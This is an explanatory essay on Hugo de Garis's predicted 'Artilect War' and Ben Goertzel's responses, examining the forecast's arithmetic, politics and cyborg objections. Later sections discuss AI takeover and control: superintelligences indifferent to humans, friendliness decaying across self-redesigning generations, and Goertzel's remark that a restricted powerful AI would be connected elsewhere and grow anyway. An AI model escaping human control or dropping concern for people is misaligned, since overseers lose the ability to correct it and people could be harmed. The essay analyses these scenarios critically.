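# Ben Goertzel and Hugo de Garis on the "Artilect War"

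## What is the Artilect War, and how did Goertzel and de Garis come to argue about it?

The Artilect War is a conflict that Hugo de Garis, a retired Australian researcher in artificial intelligence (AI), predicts for the second half of the twenty-first century. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. He expects people to split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects despite the risk to humanity, and Terrans, who oppose building them and would eventually fight to prevent it. He thinks the war will kill billions of people, which he calls "gigadeath".

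Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher nineteen years younger than de Garis, has spent his career trying to build machines that could lead to artilects. He helped supervise a laboratory at de Garis's university, wrote papers with him and co-edited the volume containing a short version of the prediction, but he doubts that the war will happen.

### Two careers

De Garis came to AI late. He took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, did computer work for industry, and at 40 went back to university in Brussels for a doctorate. He then spent eight years in Japan, most of them at the research institute ATR, where he designed the CAM-Brain Machine. (CAM stands for "cellular automata machine", a grid of simple cells that each change state according to their neighbours.)

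De Garis wanted to evolve a brain piece by piece. Each piece would be a small neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells. An engineer lists the outputs the network should give for particular inputs. The machine then breeds candidate networks, scores them against that list, keeps and varies the better ones, and repeats the process. De Garis hoped that wiring enough of these networks together would produce a brain.

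Goertzel described the machine around 2001 in a profile, *Hugo de Garis*, when he knew de Garis only "a little". It ran its one task as fast as 10,000 Pentium III computers. Four existed, priced at $400,000 each. Goertzel admired the machine but saw a limitation. Somebody has to specify the right output for each input, and much of what a mind learns, such as how to deal with other minds, can't be specified that way. De Garis made no grand claims for the machine either. He told people that real AI was many decades away because nobody yet knew how a brain stores a memory.

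Money was a constant problem for de Garis. He had aimed for a billion artificial neurons by 2001, but Starlab, the Brussels laboratory he had moved to, went bankrupt that year. He taught at Utah State University until 2006 and then moved to China, where he directed the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University on a budget of 3 million yuan over four years from 2008. The project kept his earlier plan but used cheaper equipment. It would evolve about 15,000 network modules, one at a time, and connect them into an artificial brain that controls a robot.

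Goertzel has worked mostly in companies. According to his curriculum vitae (Goertzel, 2021), he earned a doctorate in mathematics in 1989, then managed more than 80 scientists and engineers at Webmind, a New York firm, and led Novamente from 2001 to 2011. Novamente gave rise to OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can think and learn across the full range of subjects, as people do. Since 2017 he has run SingularityNET, a blockchain-based platform for AI services and AGI research. He also founded the main AGI conference series, where he and de Garis began to meet regularly.

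At a Washington workshop in May 2006, Goertzel and de Garis took part in a discussion of how soon AGI might come, published in the proceedings as Franklin, de Garis and colleagues (2006), *Panel Discussion*. The next month de Garis joined Novamente's advisory board. The first full conference, AGI-08, followed in Memphis in March 2008. Its programme lists de Garis presenting the China-Brain Project and then sitting on a panel with Goertzel. At a workshop on social and ethical questions straight after the conference, de Garis spoke on the Artilect War and Goertzel on AGI and the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence might start to increase very fast. Goertzel, Pei Wang and Stan Franklin edited the conference volume, which includes de Garis (2008), *The Artilect War*.

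They worked together most closely over the next two years. Goertzel became co-supervisor of the Artificial Brain Lab at Xiamen, where a Chinese government grant funded work on how a humanoid robot could learn by imitation and reward. He held the first AGI Summer School at the university in the summer of 2009. They co-wrote a chapter on the brain project, de Garis, Goertzel and Xiaoxi (2010), *The China Brain Project*. They also edited a special issue on artificial brains, published in December 2010. The dblp bibliography's *Neurocomputing, Volume 74* (2010) lists their joint editorial and a two-part survey of the field. De Garis was lead author of the part on large-scale brain simulations, and Goertzel led the part on "cognitive architectures", which borrow from biology without copying the brain cell by cell. The split suited their views, since de Garis expected that real AI would have to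 wait for advances in neuroscience, while Goertzel was already building software designs for a mind. De Garis retired at the end of 2010.

### A prediction from 1989

De Garis had the idea of the war long before he and Goertzel became friends. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, an *AI Magazine* article published while Goertzel was finishing his doctorate, de Garis (1989) forecast that one question would dominate the politics of the coming century: who or what is to be the dominant species on the planet? He called for a world conference on the "artilect debate".

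De Garis named the two camps, the "Cosmists" and the "Terras", in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he wrote for a philosophy journal in May 1989. He predicted a bitter conflict between them that would become military and planet-wide. He also explained the Terras' fear. An artilect, as he defines it, is intelligent enough to alter itself. It makes changes partly at random and keeps those that work, much as evolution does. Humans could build in a moral code at the start, but they could not follow the later changes well enough to know whether the code had survived.

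In 1990 de Garis still saw two ways to avoid conflict. A world government might ban artilects, or at least suspend work on them. Failing that, the Cosmists could move to a distant planet and build their artilects there at their own risk, though he granted that the artilects might return. By August 1997, leaving Earth no longer offered a way to avoid conflict. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a mailing-list summary of an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*, describes the Cosmists fleeing into space and the Terrans chasing them to destroy them. "Terrans" was by then the settled name for the Cosmists' opponents.

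De Garis put a full draft of his book *The Artilect War* online in 2001 and published the book in 2005. In the draft (de Garis, 2001), he says he has lain awake looking for a realistic way to avoid gigadeath and has not found one. In 1990, world government was the body that might stop the war, but in the 2008 paper the Terrans seize it in order to start the war.

### How the war begins

The paper that de Garis gave in Memphis as *The Artilect War* is the most compact version of his argument. It starts with hardware. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled every year or two since the 1960s, and he extends that trend until a single atom stores a bit, which he expected by about 2020. That date has passed, and nobody sells such a memory. "Reversible" computing, which in principle avoids the heat of ordinary circuits, would let engineers build solid three-dimensional machines of any size,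 with parts supplied by molecular engineering. These machines would be too complicated to design by hand, so engineers would evolve them, as he had been doing with his networks, and grow them by methods learned from embryo development. Quantum computers would add still more power.

None of this alone would make a machine think, so de Garis relies on neuroscience for that step. In his account, molecule-sized robots would explore the living brain, researchers would work out how its circuits produce intelligence, and brain builders would copy the results into their products.

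The politics then begins with household robots, which get better every year. After replacing their robots a few times, owners notice that the gap between the robots and themselves is closing. They start to ask whether it should be allowed to close, and a debate among technical people becomes public. Cosmist and Terran political parties form, along with a third, the Cyborgists, who want to become artilects by adding machine parts to their own brains.

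Besides curiosity, de Garis gives two reasons why nobody would simply stop developing artilects. He says the artificial-brain industry will be the largest in the world by then, and the defence ministries of the United States and China will each be afraid to let the other get ahead in robot soldiers.

So the quarrel turns violent. People assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn or sabotage robot factories. The Terrans can defeat human Cosmists but could not defeat artilects, so their window for a first strike closes once artilects exist. They reason that it is better to kill a few million Cosmists than to risk the lives of billions of human beings, so they take over the world government in a coup and begin a purge. The Cosmists, who have followed the Terrans' arguments all along, have foreseen when the attack would come and armed themselves, and they hit back at once.

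De Garis's prediction of war depends mostly on the window. If the Terrans had unlimited time, they could keep arguing, lose an election and try again. But each year of delay reduces their chance of winning, and each side's preparations give the other a reason to move sooner. The window is open only while artilects are still hypothetical, which is when the case for mass killing is weakest, and de Garis does not really deal with this difficulty. The Terrans would have to persuade enough people to commit murder because of a forecast. He would presumably answer that people will see the forecast coming true as their kitchen robots improve each year. That could cause a great deal of alarm, but not necessarily a purge.

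The coup is also hard to reconcile with the arms race. If the United States and China are still rivals, each with a Cosmist defence ministry, it is unclear what world government there would be to capture or what forces it would command.

### What the speeds show

De Garis gets his figure for the brain by multiplication. It has about 10^11 neurons (a hundred billion), each neuron connects to about 10^4 others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second:

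10^11 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^16 bits a second.

For the artilect he takes an object that fits in the hand. It contains about 10^24 atoms, each storing one bit, and each can switch in a femtosecond, so 10^15 times a second. That comes to 10^39; he gives "roughly" 10^40, and next to the other assumptions a factor of ten hardly matters. An asteroid-sized artilect gets 10^52. The step up is a factor of 10^12, about what one gets by enlarging a cube ten centimetres wide into a cube a kilometre wide. Dividing by the brain's rate gives the ratios:

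10^40 ÷ 10^16 = 10^24, a trillion trillion, for the handheld machine;

10^52 ÷ 10^16 = 10^36, a trillion trillion trillion, for the asteroid.

De Garis presents this as proof that artilects will have "mental capacities" trillions of trillions of times above ours, but the calculation is only about switching speed. Nobody has a unit of intelligence in which one mind could be 10^24 times another, and a fast machine running a useless program is still useless. He partly concedes this. He notes that the supercomputers of 2008 were already close to 10^16 bits a second and were nowhere near human intelligence, and he writes that the artilect would be godlike *if* someone can make it intelligent. His own CAM-Brain Machine illustrates the gap between speed and intelligence, since it had the speed of 10,000 computers but still needed a person to tell it the right answers.

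He has a better reply to this objection in the 2001 draft. Nature assembles molecules into an intelligent, conscious being every time a child is born, he argues, so it is possible, and sooner or later science will learn to copy the process. That is a reasonable argument for human-level machines, but it doesn't support the 10^24 figure. The paper's political argument mostly doesn't depend on such large numbers, though, because a machine clearly more capable than people, and still improving, would be enough to frighten the Terrans.

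### From Napoleon to gigadeath

De Garis bases the death toll on a graph of people killed in major wars. The graph shows 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He extends the curve to the late twenty-first century and gets "billions".

That is three data points, and the answer depends on the curve one draws through them. If deaths grow by a constant percentage each year, the fifty- to hundredfold rise between 1815 and 1945 means they doubled about every 20 to 23 years, and a major war in 2090 would kill between 4 and 17 billion people. The upper figure is about twice the number of people now alive. If deaths instead grow by a constant *amount* each year, the same points give 100 to 200 million in 2090, which is still terrible but well short of gigadeath. Nothing in the data favours one curve over the other. The points also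 represent only the largest wars of their time, and the graph has no points for the six decades between 1945 and the paper.

De Garis had touched on a simpler argument for the same conclusion, one that needs no trend line, in 1990, when he compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. Weapons that could kill billions have existed for a long time, so a world war fought with the weapons of 2090 could plausibly kill billions too. But this is true of any world war, whatever its cause, and the graph is not evidence that a war over artilects is more likely.

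### A show of hands

After his lectures, de Garis usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about one in ten to say yes, but the votes split about 50/50, sometimes 60/40 one way or the other. This made him gloomier, because he took the even split as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be.

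The votes are interesting but prove very little. The voters had chosen to attend a talk on godlike machines and had just spent an hour listening to de Garis, who finds the idea magnificent. He reports neither audience sizes nor vote counts. Raising a hand required no commitment, and the question didn't allow answers such as "later", "only under strict control" or "I don't know". He also says that most people he met were, like himself, highly ambivalent. This weakens his reading of the votes, because a 50/50 split can come from a population of ambivalent people as well as from two armed camps, and only the camps would suggest that a war was starting.

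De Garis is torn over whether to build artilects, and in the 2001 draft he calls himself publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. To explain his Cosmist side, he imagines a visitor who came to Earth three billion years ago and altered the bacteria so that they could never evolve into anything larger, which would have meant no animals, no people and no Beethoven. He thinks that refusing to build artilects would be a loss of that kind. But his second wife's mother died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he is horrified that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath". He decided to continue his research, since he thought the dangerous stage was decades off, and to start the public argument early enough for humanity to choose.

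### Four claims

It is easy to accept or reject the Artilect War whole, and de Garis's way of telling it encourages that. But it contains four claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal:

1. Artilects are feasible.
2. Opinion on building them will split deeply.
3. The split will become a war.
4. The war will kill billions.

His prediction requires all four of them, so it is less likely than any one alone. If each had an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the prediction would have about a 41 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it would have about a 6 per cent chance.

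Goertzel and de Garis agree about feasibility, which is a question for engineers. Testing the claim about opinion would require surveys of whole populations, repeated over years, that measure how strongly people feel as well as which side they choose. The claim that division would lead to war is the hardest to support, and de Garis's favourite comparison does little to support it. He likens the artilect question to the question of who should own capital, which split the world into capitalist and communist blocs. That split was deep and lasted for decades, and both sides had nuclear weapons, but the two superpowers never fought the all-out war that many people expected. De Garis can answer that the survival of the species is a higher stake than the ownership of factories, and that the Cold War had no deadline after which one side was certain to lose. If the artilect dispute has no such deadline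 either, the death toll he predicts is largely irrelevant.

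## What does Goertzel accept in the prediction, and why does he doubt the war?

Goertzel agrees with de Garis that people can build artilects, and he expects them to argue for much of the century about whether they should. He doubts that the argument will lead to a world war. He first said so around 2001, when he hardly knew de Garis. By 2010, when the two were working together, he admitted that people might turn violent over it, but he still didn't share de Garis's forecast.

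### What would people fight about?

Goertzel begins his profile, *Hugo de Garis*, with a colleague asking him whether de Garis was "truly insane or not". Goertzel answers no, but he thinks de Garis contradicts himself. De Garis was building brains while telling people that brain building might destroy the world. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had also recently warned the public about new technology while continuing to work in the industry, but their own work was only indirectly connected to the technologies that worried them. Goertzel admired de Garis for considering the danger at all, since most of their colleagues kept to narrow research problems.

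Goertzel calls the dilemma "real and inescapable", but he finds the political forecast much less convincing than the science. He doubts there will be another world war, and if there is one, he suspects people will fight it over religion, money and national pride. He expects the dispute about AI to get mixed up with all the older ones.

Goertzel accepts that artilects are feasible. He also accepts that opinion will divide, but he expects something messier than two camps. He doubts that this division will lead to war, and he offers no separate argument about the death toll.

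The profile states the suspicion about religion, money and pride in one sentence and gives no argument for it, but there is a plausible one. In a war between Cosmists and Terrans, American Terrans and Chinese Terrans would have to fight on the same side, each against their own countrymen. Most of them would also have loyalties to a religion, an employer and a country that would compete with the Terran cause, and people who disagree about everything else would be hard to organise into an army.

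De Garis could reply that his account already includes all three of Goertzel's causes. In it, Cosmists treat building artilects as a kind of religion, the artificial-brain industry is the largest in the world, and the United States and China are rivals. But both countries' defence ministries are also Cosmist, so a war between the two countries would set two Cosmist powers against each other, with Terran civilians on both sides. Such a war could be terrible, and artilects could matter a great deal in it, but it would not be the war between Cosmists and Terrans that he predicts.

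### Two meanings of Cosmism

Goertzel later wrote a book about Cosmism, *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), but he uses the word more broadly than de Garis does. He describes Cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the universe, with joy, growth and choice as its main values. He says he picked the name for lack of a better one. His blog draft of the book's opening chapters, *What Is Cosmism?* (Goertzel, 2010), traces the term to the Russian Cosmists of the nineteenth century. The best known of them, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, believed that colonising space would perfect the human race. Goertzel calls de Garis's use of the word "generally harmonious" with his own, though not identical.

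The main aim of de Garis's Cosmists is to build artilects. As he presents their case, humans live about 80 years in a universe that is billions of years old and contains a trillion trillion stars. Artilects could travel through that universe and understand it, and ordinary human concerns look "pathetic" by comparison. Most Cosmists reject traditional religion but still have religious impulses, which the grandeur of the project satisfies.

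Goertzel agrees with a good deal of this. He offers Cosmism as a philosophy that fits with science and can serve some of the purposes that religions have served. He also thinks that "building a god", a superhumanly intelligent and benevolent being, could be an excellent way forward. When an interviewer asked about Goertzel's book, de Garis replied that the two of them had essentially the same vision, in which humanity's destiny is to be a stepping stone towards artilects. They disagreed about the politics, with Goertzel optimistic that the artilects would rise peacefully and de Garis expecting a war that would kill billions.

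De Garis overstates the agreement, because "destiny" is his idea, not Goertzel's. Goertzel quotes the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's suggestion that our role on this planet may be to create God, but he drops the assumption that a species has a preset role. He sees building a god as an option, and says people don't yet understand its risks and benefits well enough to know whether it is the best thing to do, or when to do it. He warns against rushing in.

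Goertzel also doesn't think of humans as a stepping stone. He wants people to be able to become more than human if they choose, preferably through a gradual "controlled ascent", and he would leave everyone else as they are. Abolishing humans by force would violate the value of choice.

Terrans would find this easier to accept than de Garis's version, but it doesn't remove their main complaint, which is that Cosmists gamble with everybody's life. People who refuse brain implants would still have to share a planet with any artilect that somebody else built. Goertzel concedes that any permanent guarantee of human welfare would be "bloody hard to come by", and he says that growth always involves risk, but this would be little comfort to Terrans who never agreed to the risk.

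Goertzel's respect for choice also has a limit. He says that under Cosmism, people who remain human would not be allowed to diminish the joy, growth and choice of everyone else. A worldwide ban on artilects would arguably do that, so if the Terrans won an election and passed one, Cosmists of Goertzel's kind would have grounds to resist it. He doesn't say how far they should go. His Cosmism favours one side of the political dispute, though it isn't a side in a war.

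Someone asked Goertzel whether he would stop his work if he knew that developing AI would directly harm a massive number of people. He answered that a path leading to necessary mass destruction is probably a poor one and that people can find a better path. His slogan is "Obsolete the dilemma!", meaning that people should change the technology, or how they look at it, until the hard choice disappears. This is sensible advice for an engineer who has time to look for alternatives, but it avoids the question, since the questioner had stipulated that the harm would happen.

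Goertzel says a Cosmist would choose a joyful, free world with no humans over a static, depressing, fascist world of humans. He considers such a choice extremely unlikely to arise, but a Terran politician would certainly quote his answer.

### "We Versus Us"

Goertzel answers de Garis directly in a chapter of the *Manifesto* called "We Versus Us". He wrote it after some readers of a draft complained of hippy-ish idealism. They said the world is full of people who want to bomb and oppress others, and that daydreams about gods don't help against them. Goertzel takes the war de Garis predicts as an example of this kind of danger and begins with a reply from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who had debated de Garis on the BBC programme *Human V2.0*.

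Kurzweil replies that a war between supporters and opponents of advanced technology would be very short, because the supporters would have much better weapons. Goertzel sees some truth in this, noting that terrorist groups from low-technology cultures have had a hard time mastering advanced weapons. But he says he can't rule out an alliance between opponents of technology and some well-equipped splinter group.

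The comparison with terrorists doesn't fit de Garis's Terrans very well. They oppose artilects but could still use other advanced technology, including missiles. In de Garis's story they also take over a world government, presumably with its weapons. Even if the war lasted only a week, a side with overwhelmingly better weapons could kill a very large number of people. Kurzweil's point bears on who would win and whether the Terrans would dare to start a war, but it gives little reason to expect fewer deaths if they did.

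Goertzel hopes that de Garis's "dark vision" never comes true, but he can't deny that some sort of violent conflict might break out between people who want to grow beyond humanity and people who want to preserve its traditional limits. He sees traces of this disagreement in current violent conflicts. He thinks the dilemma will almost surely become obsolete with time, though getting there "might not entirely be pretty".

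Goertzel concedes more here than in the 2001 profile, but "some sort of violent conflict" could mean a few bombings, which would be far less than gigadeath.

Goertzel's hope rests partly on his view that humans on both sides of any conflict share one nature, so that "us versus them" is really "we versus us". But he then quotes a lyric by the punk band Gogol Bordello about how "them" do not think the same, which is close to de Garis's point. De Garis's Cosmists arm themselves because they have read what the Terrans are planning. A war can start even if only one side believes it has enemies, because the other side then has to prepare whatever it believes.

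Goertzel's optimism is also partly a deliberate policy. He recommends estimating risks coldly, including the risk of violent opposition, and then acting with a strong belief in success, as athletes do. This could make practical sense, because both camps have more reason to arm if they are convinced that war is coming. De Garis has chosen the opposite policy of raising the alarm early, but neither man's attitude is evidence about what will happen.

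The two men draw different conclusions from the arms race. De Garis thinks the dispute will end in war because rival militaries won't stop. Goertzel agrees that many groups are developing powerful technologies without coordination, often for military purposes, and says a peaceful, well-organised world would almost surely handle them differently. In the actual world, he sees a strong but not unassailable argument for developing beneficial technology quickly, before somebody develops the destructive kind. He also considers an extreme version of this, in which people build a benevolent AGI to manage dangerous technologies for them, as a sort of "AI babysitter".

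From the Terrans' point of view, this plan would make things worse. A group hurrying to build a benevolent artilect would shorten the time the Terrans had left to strike, and the Terrans would have to take the builders' word that it was benevolent.

### Could people become the artilects?

The war can happen only if some people stay human and object to artilects. Cyborgists hope to avoid it, because if everybody gradually becomes an artilect, no Terrans will be left.

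Kurzweil expects something like this to happen anyway. In *We Are Becoming Cyborgs* (Kurzweil, 2002), he points out that computers began as large machines in air-conditioned rooms, then moved onto desks and into pockets. He expects them to move into bodies and brains next, until people are more nonbiological than biological. Surgeons already replace hips, knees and heart valves, and some patients have brain implants. He argues that nearly everyone will use such technology, so there won't be many Terrans. This is an objection to de Garis's claim about divided opinion, and if it is right, the later steps in de Garis's prediction never begin.

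Goertzel's Cosmism also includes the Cyborgist route. *What Is Cosmism?* lists ten convictions, written mostly by the futurist Giulio Prisco and edited by Goertzel. The first is that humans will merge with technology, though some will choose to stay human. De Garis puts people who want to build artilects and people who want to become them in separate camps, but a Cosmist in Goertzel's sense can want both.

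Goertzel and de Garis discussed the subject in "Will There be Cyborgs?", a dialogue from a series that Goertzel made for *H+ Magazine*, an online magazine about using technology to go beyond human limits. He reprinted the dialogue in *Between Ape and Artilect* (Goertzel, 2013). He conducted most of the series by email in late 2010 and early 2011, sending questions, replying to the answers and editing each exchange into a conversation.

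De Garis had already answered the Cyborgists in his 2008 paper. Terrans, de Garis writes, would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, because even the matter added to a human brain could process information at an enormous rate. His own figures show what he means. Suppose someone adds a speck with a millionth of the atoms in his handheld artilect, so 10^18 atoms, each storing one bit and switching 10^15 times a second:

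10^18 × 10^15 = 10^33 bits a second;

10^33 ÷ 10^16 = 10^17.

The speck would be a hundred thousand trillion times as fast as the brain it was attached to. The person's original brain would contribute almost nothing to their combined processing, and the Terrans would ask in what sense this was still a person.

The Terrans would therefore count cyborgs as Cosmists and kill them in the same purge. De Garis also thinks the Terrans would be horrified to see their own children turn into something alien. In his view, alarm would spread as cyborgs became common in daily life, and the Terrans would strike sooner, even though the Cyborgists see becoming cyborgs as a way to avoid the war.

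This answer helps with a weakness in de Garis's argument, which is that the Terrans must commit mass murder because of machines that don't exist yet. Cyborgs would already exist, and some might be the Terrans' neighbours. But the answer depends heavily on how large each step towards becoming a cyborg is. Suppose a woman gets an artificial hip, then a hearing implant, and ten years later a device that helps her memory. Her neighbours wouldn't see her stop being human on any particular day. The Terrans would have to agree on a line, and wherever they drew it, some of them would have a mother or a son on the wrong side, which would make a purge much harder to organise than an attack on a robot factory.

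If a single speck really multiplied someone's abilities by 10^17, the Cyborgists would have no gradual route, because the first person to have the operation would immediately become an artilect. But speed alone isn't intelligence, so the steps could stay small for a long time, which favours Kurzweil's view. Goertzel still questions how much, or how fast, a human mind can change without losing its humanity or its identity.

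Kurzweil also doesn't need everyone to accept implants, but the Cyborgists' promise of no conflict depends on almost everyone doing so. If nine people in ten merged with machines, that would still leave more than 800 million who hadn't, at today's population. They would probably be too weak to win a war, but they might be frightened enough to support one while they still had a chance.

### Would the Terrans go to war?

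Even a large Terran movement might never fight. People who oppose new technologies have rarely had much power and have usually not been warlike. The English Luddites smashed machines in the 1810s, and the government sent soldiers against them. Later opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops mostly marched, sued and lobbied, with some sabotage. If this pattern held, artilects would lead to protests, taxes on the companies that build them and perhaps a few burned factories. De Garis also predicts burned factories, so the objection applies to his next prediction, that the Terrans will go from sabotage to seizing a world government.

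De Garis expects passions to run higher than in recent wars, because those were about the survival of countries rather than the species. People who believe in the threat may well feel that strongly, but they would still need an army, and his own scenario puts the defence ministries on the Cosmists' side.

Artilects might also arrive before most potential Terrans have thought about them. In de Garis's account, the public has years of warning from its household robots. If researchers instead made a sudden breakthrough in one laboratory, people would have no time to form parties or arm. Goertzel's own timetable supports this possibility. In a 2007 lecture he said that humanity could reach a positive Singularity within ten years if enough people really tried, and he repeated this in 2010. De Garis put his war in the second half of the century. A fast arrival would prevent the war because the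 first-strike window would close before anybody used it. The danger that worried the Terrans would remain, since the artilects might still decide to wipe people out.

De Garis's argument is stronger without the mass movements. Suppose a prime minister learns from a reliable intelligence service that a hostile country will have a rapidly self-improving, superhuman AI within two years. The deadline is reason enough to attack, even without a Terran party, a world government or a philosophy of human destiny, because an attack that is possible this year may be hopeless in three. Governments already have bombers, and a few people can order their use.

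De Garis's reason for striking first still applies in this case, but his division of humanity into Cosmists and Terrans does not, since the prime minister might be happy to build an artilect at home. The case is also much closer to the war over national pride that Goertzel thought more likely in 2001. The first target would probably be a laboratory or a computing centre, and the attackers would have no reason to hunt down Cosmists around the world. Whether millions or billions of people died would depend on the other country's weapons and whether it used them in return.

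## What have the two said to each other in public, from 2010 to 2026?

In 2011 de Garis interviewed Goertzel about what might convince the world that AGI is practical, for an *H+ Magazine* series in which Goertzel usually asked the questions. The 28-page interview, "Seeking the Sputnik of AGI", appears in Goertzel's book *Between Ape and Artilect*. The subject bears on the Artilect War because companies and governments will race to build AGI only if they believe it is possible.

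### A Sputnik for AGI

Goertzel's "AGI Sputnik" would be a demonstration that did for thinking machines what Sputnik did for space technology. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 showed the public that the technology worked, and both superpowers spent heavily on space for years afterwards. LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment*, an entry in an online community's encyclopedia, traces the term to this interview. According to the entry, the comparison implies only that people outside the field would start to believe in AGI, not that governments would pay for it. Goertzel hoped to use such a demonstration to raise money for OpenCog.

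Goertzel thought that if a "Sputnik" event came soon, the new money would help computer science reach AGI before anyone managed to simulate a brain. De Garis expected the missing knowledge to come from neuroscience, and he expected that to take decades. A Sputnik could therefore bring artilects earlier than de Garis expected, leaving the public fewer years to argue about them.

The following year, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that a government ban on AGI would probably fail to stop such a race, whether it came before or after the demonstration. Before it, AI products already make money, and nobody can say exactly where a clever search engine ends and AGI begins. After it, the benefits would be obvious, and although some countries might ban AGI, others would press on while diplomats were still negotiating. Countries can often detect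 each other's nuclear tests from far away, but a secret programming project is much harder to find.

Goertzel and Pitt allow one exception. If progress stalled after the demonstration, governments might have time to agree on treaties. Otherwise they think a failed ban could be worse than none, because it would leave the work to "rogue nations" that might care less about ethics.

This argument supports de Garis's prediction of war by ruling out a worldwide ban, which he still saw in 1990 as a peaceful way out. But it also weakens the prediction, because Terrans can't bomb a secret project they can't find.

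The demonstration eventually came from OpenAI's ChatGPT. In 2026 Goertzel appeared on *Doom Debates*, hosted by Liron Shapira, who is much more pessimistic about AI. In the transcript, Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel says the people who control the money didn't really try to build AGI until ChatGPT "hit them in the head". Now trillion-dollar companies are working on it. The 2011 idea has held up well, since most of this money went into software rather than brain simulation, though very little of it went to OpenCog.

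### On film and at Future Day

The documentary *Singularity or Bust* shows the two men before the Sputnik interview. Raj Dye, a film-maker who had once programmed AI, followed them around Hong Kong and Xiamen in the summer of 2009. The 45-minute film, which Danaylov (2013) calls a "road movie", also features a three-foot-tall humanoid robot.

De Garis describes the war in an extract that appeared online in November 2013. In the film, Goertzel says he had wanted to build starships and time machines and to make people live forever, but decided in his late twenties to put 80 per cent of his time into thinking machines. He still expects AGI to deliver some of the rest, and he told Shapira that it could cure ageing and end scarcity. These benefits are more ordinary than de Garis's godlike minds travelling through space, and a Terran politician would find them harder to campaign against.

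Adam Ford, who records interviews with futurists, also filmed the pair. *Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a page from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), lists a video called "Hugo de Garis & Ben Goertzel on the Singularity". It also gives the questions Ford asked de Garis, including what people could gain from strong AI and what they could lose if the gamble fails.

The two men met again in 2025 and 2026 for Future Day, an informal celebration of the future held around 1 March. In 2025 they discussed AGI and the Singularity. In 2026 they discussed the war itself, under the title "The Artilect War: Inevitable Conflict or Aesthetic Survival?", with Ford as moderator.

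Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* announces the 2026 recording and lists its timings. De Garis spoke first, for more than 21 minutes, Goertzel replied for 14, and they then talked for 11. Ford asked what would motivate an AI to act morally, and Goertzel spent nearly ten minutes on whether superintelligence would be indifferent or compassionate. Later they returned to an old disagreement over whether to build AGI by engineering it or by copying the brain.

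The question in the announcement was whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. The answer depends on how the number one species would behave, which both men have discussed elsewhere in 2026.

### Would a friendly machine build another friendly machine?

One question in the debate was whether friendliness built into a first AGI would survive once each machine designs the next, a worry de Garis had raised in 1990.

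A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. If each machine has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its concern for people, the chance that the concern lasts through 100 generations is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or about 37 per cent.

But suppose the machines also get better at checking their successors, so that the risk of failure starts at 1 per cent and halves with each generation. The concern then has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting, however many generations follow. It can therefore last through a long chain of successors if the checking improves faster than the designs become harder to check.

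Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* summarises a 90-minute interview in which de Garis is impressed by current AI systems and treats them almost as intellectual companions. He still doubts that humanity can guarantee long-term control over machines that keep improving themselves.

Goertzel doesn't expect long-term control either. He told Shapira that if people tried to restrict a powerful AI, somebody would connect it to another system and it would start to grow anyway. He relies instead on the machine's own values. He says he has a "reasonably rigorous" mathematical argument that an already compassionate AGI with the right design will probably stay compassionate as it changes itself. Roughly, the argument is that a powerful enough machine could simulate the effects of a change before making it, and reject any that would damage its goals.

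The argument works only above a certain level of intelligence and computing power. Goertzel hasn't managed to extend it to a machine that is barely as intelligent as a person, so it is weakest for the period he thinks is most dangerous, between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence.

His team has already met a small version of the problem. OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with a symbolic memory, can rewrite its own code while it talks to a user, and has sometimes broken itself doing so. The team now makes it test changes on a clone first. This is a sensible way to catch obvious failures, but a clone that worked perfectly and was slightly less compassionate would also pass, unless somebody had found a way to measure compassion. Goertzel's team hadn't yet added the goal system that is supposed to make the agent compassionate, so the experiments so far provide little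 evidence about whether compassion lasts.

### Forests, butterflies and ant hills

"Aesthetic survival" in the debate's title refers to the hope that a superintelligence would keep humans because it liked having them around, as people do with forests and butterflies. This isn't very reassuring, because people have also cut down many forests, and collectors who love butterflies may kill them for display. A superintelligence that found humans beautiful might also be satisfied with keeping a few thousand of them.

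De Garis draws a bleaker conclusion from how people treat other species. Goertzel and Pitt summarise his 2005 book as arguing that humans exploit less intelligent creatures, so there is a vanishingly small chance that a vastly superhuman mind would worry about human benefit. Goertzel makes a similar comparison in TechRadar's *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*. He says he doesn't see why a super-AI would enslave or hate people, but adds that he mows down ants and their ant hills when he builds a house.

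Goertzel hopes that a superintelligence will be compassionate, but his argument for this covers only machines that start out kind. He told Shapira that a superintelligence may well converge on compassionate values "even if it starts off kind of nasty", then admitted that he had tried to convince himself of this and had not yet managed it.

He does argue that superintelligences would cooperate with each other, because agents that share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents that hide things and fight. That may be true, but it gives people little protection. Cooperation is useful when the other side has something to offer, and people may have no more to offer a superintelligence than ants have to offer someone building a house.

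Shapira pressed Goertzel on the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, however cruel or silly. Goertzel called the thesis "dishonest and misleading", but he agreed that it is probably true in principle. He objected that we can learn little from it about the machines people will actually build, because their makers won't pick a mind at random. He compared it to worrying that a random child wouldn't love him, when he had raised his own children.

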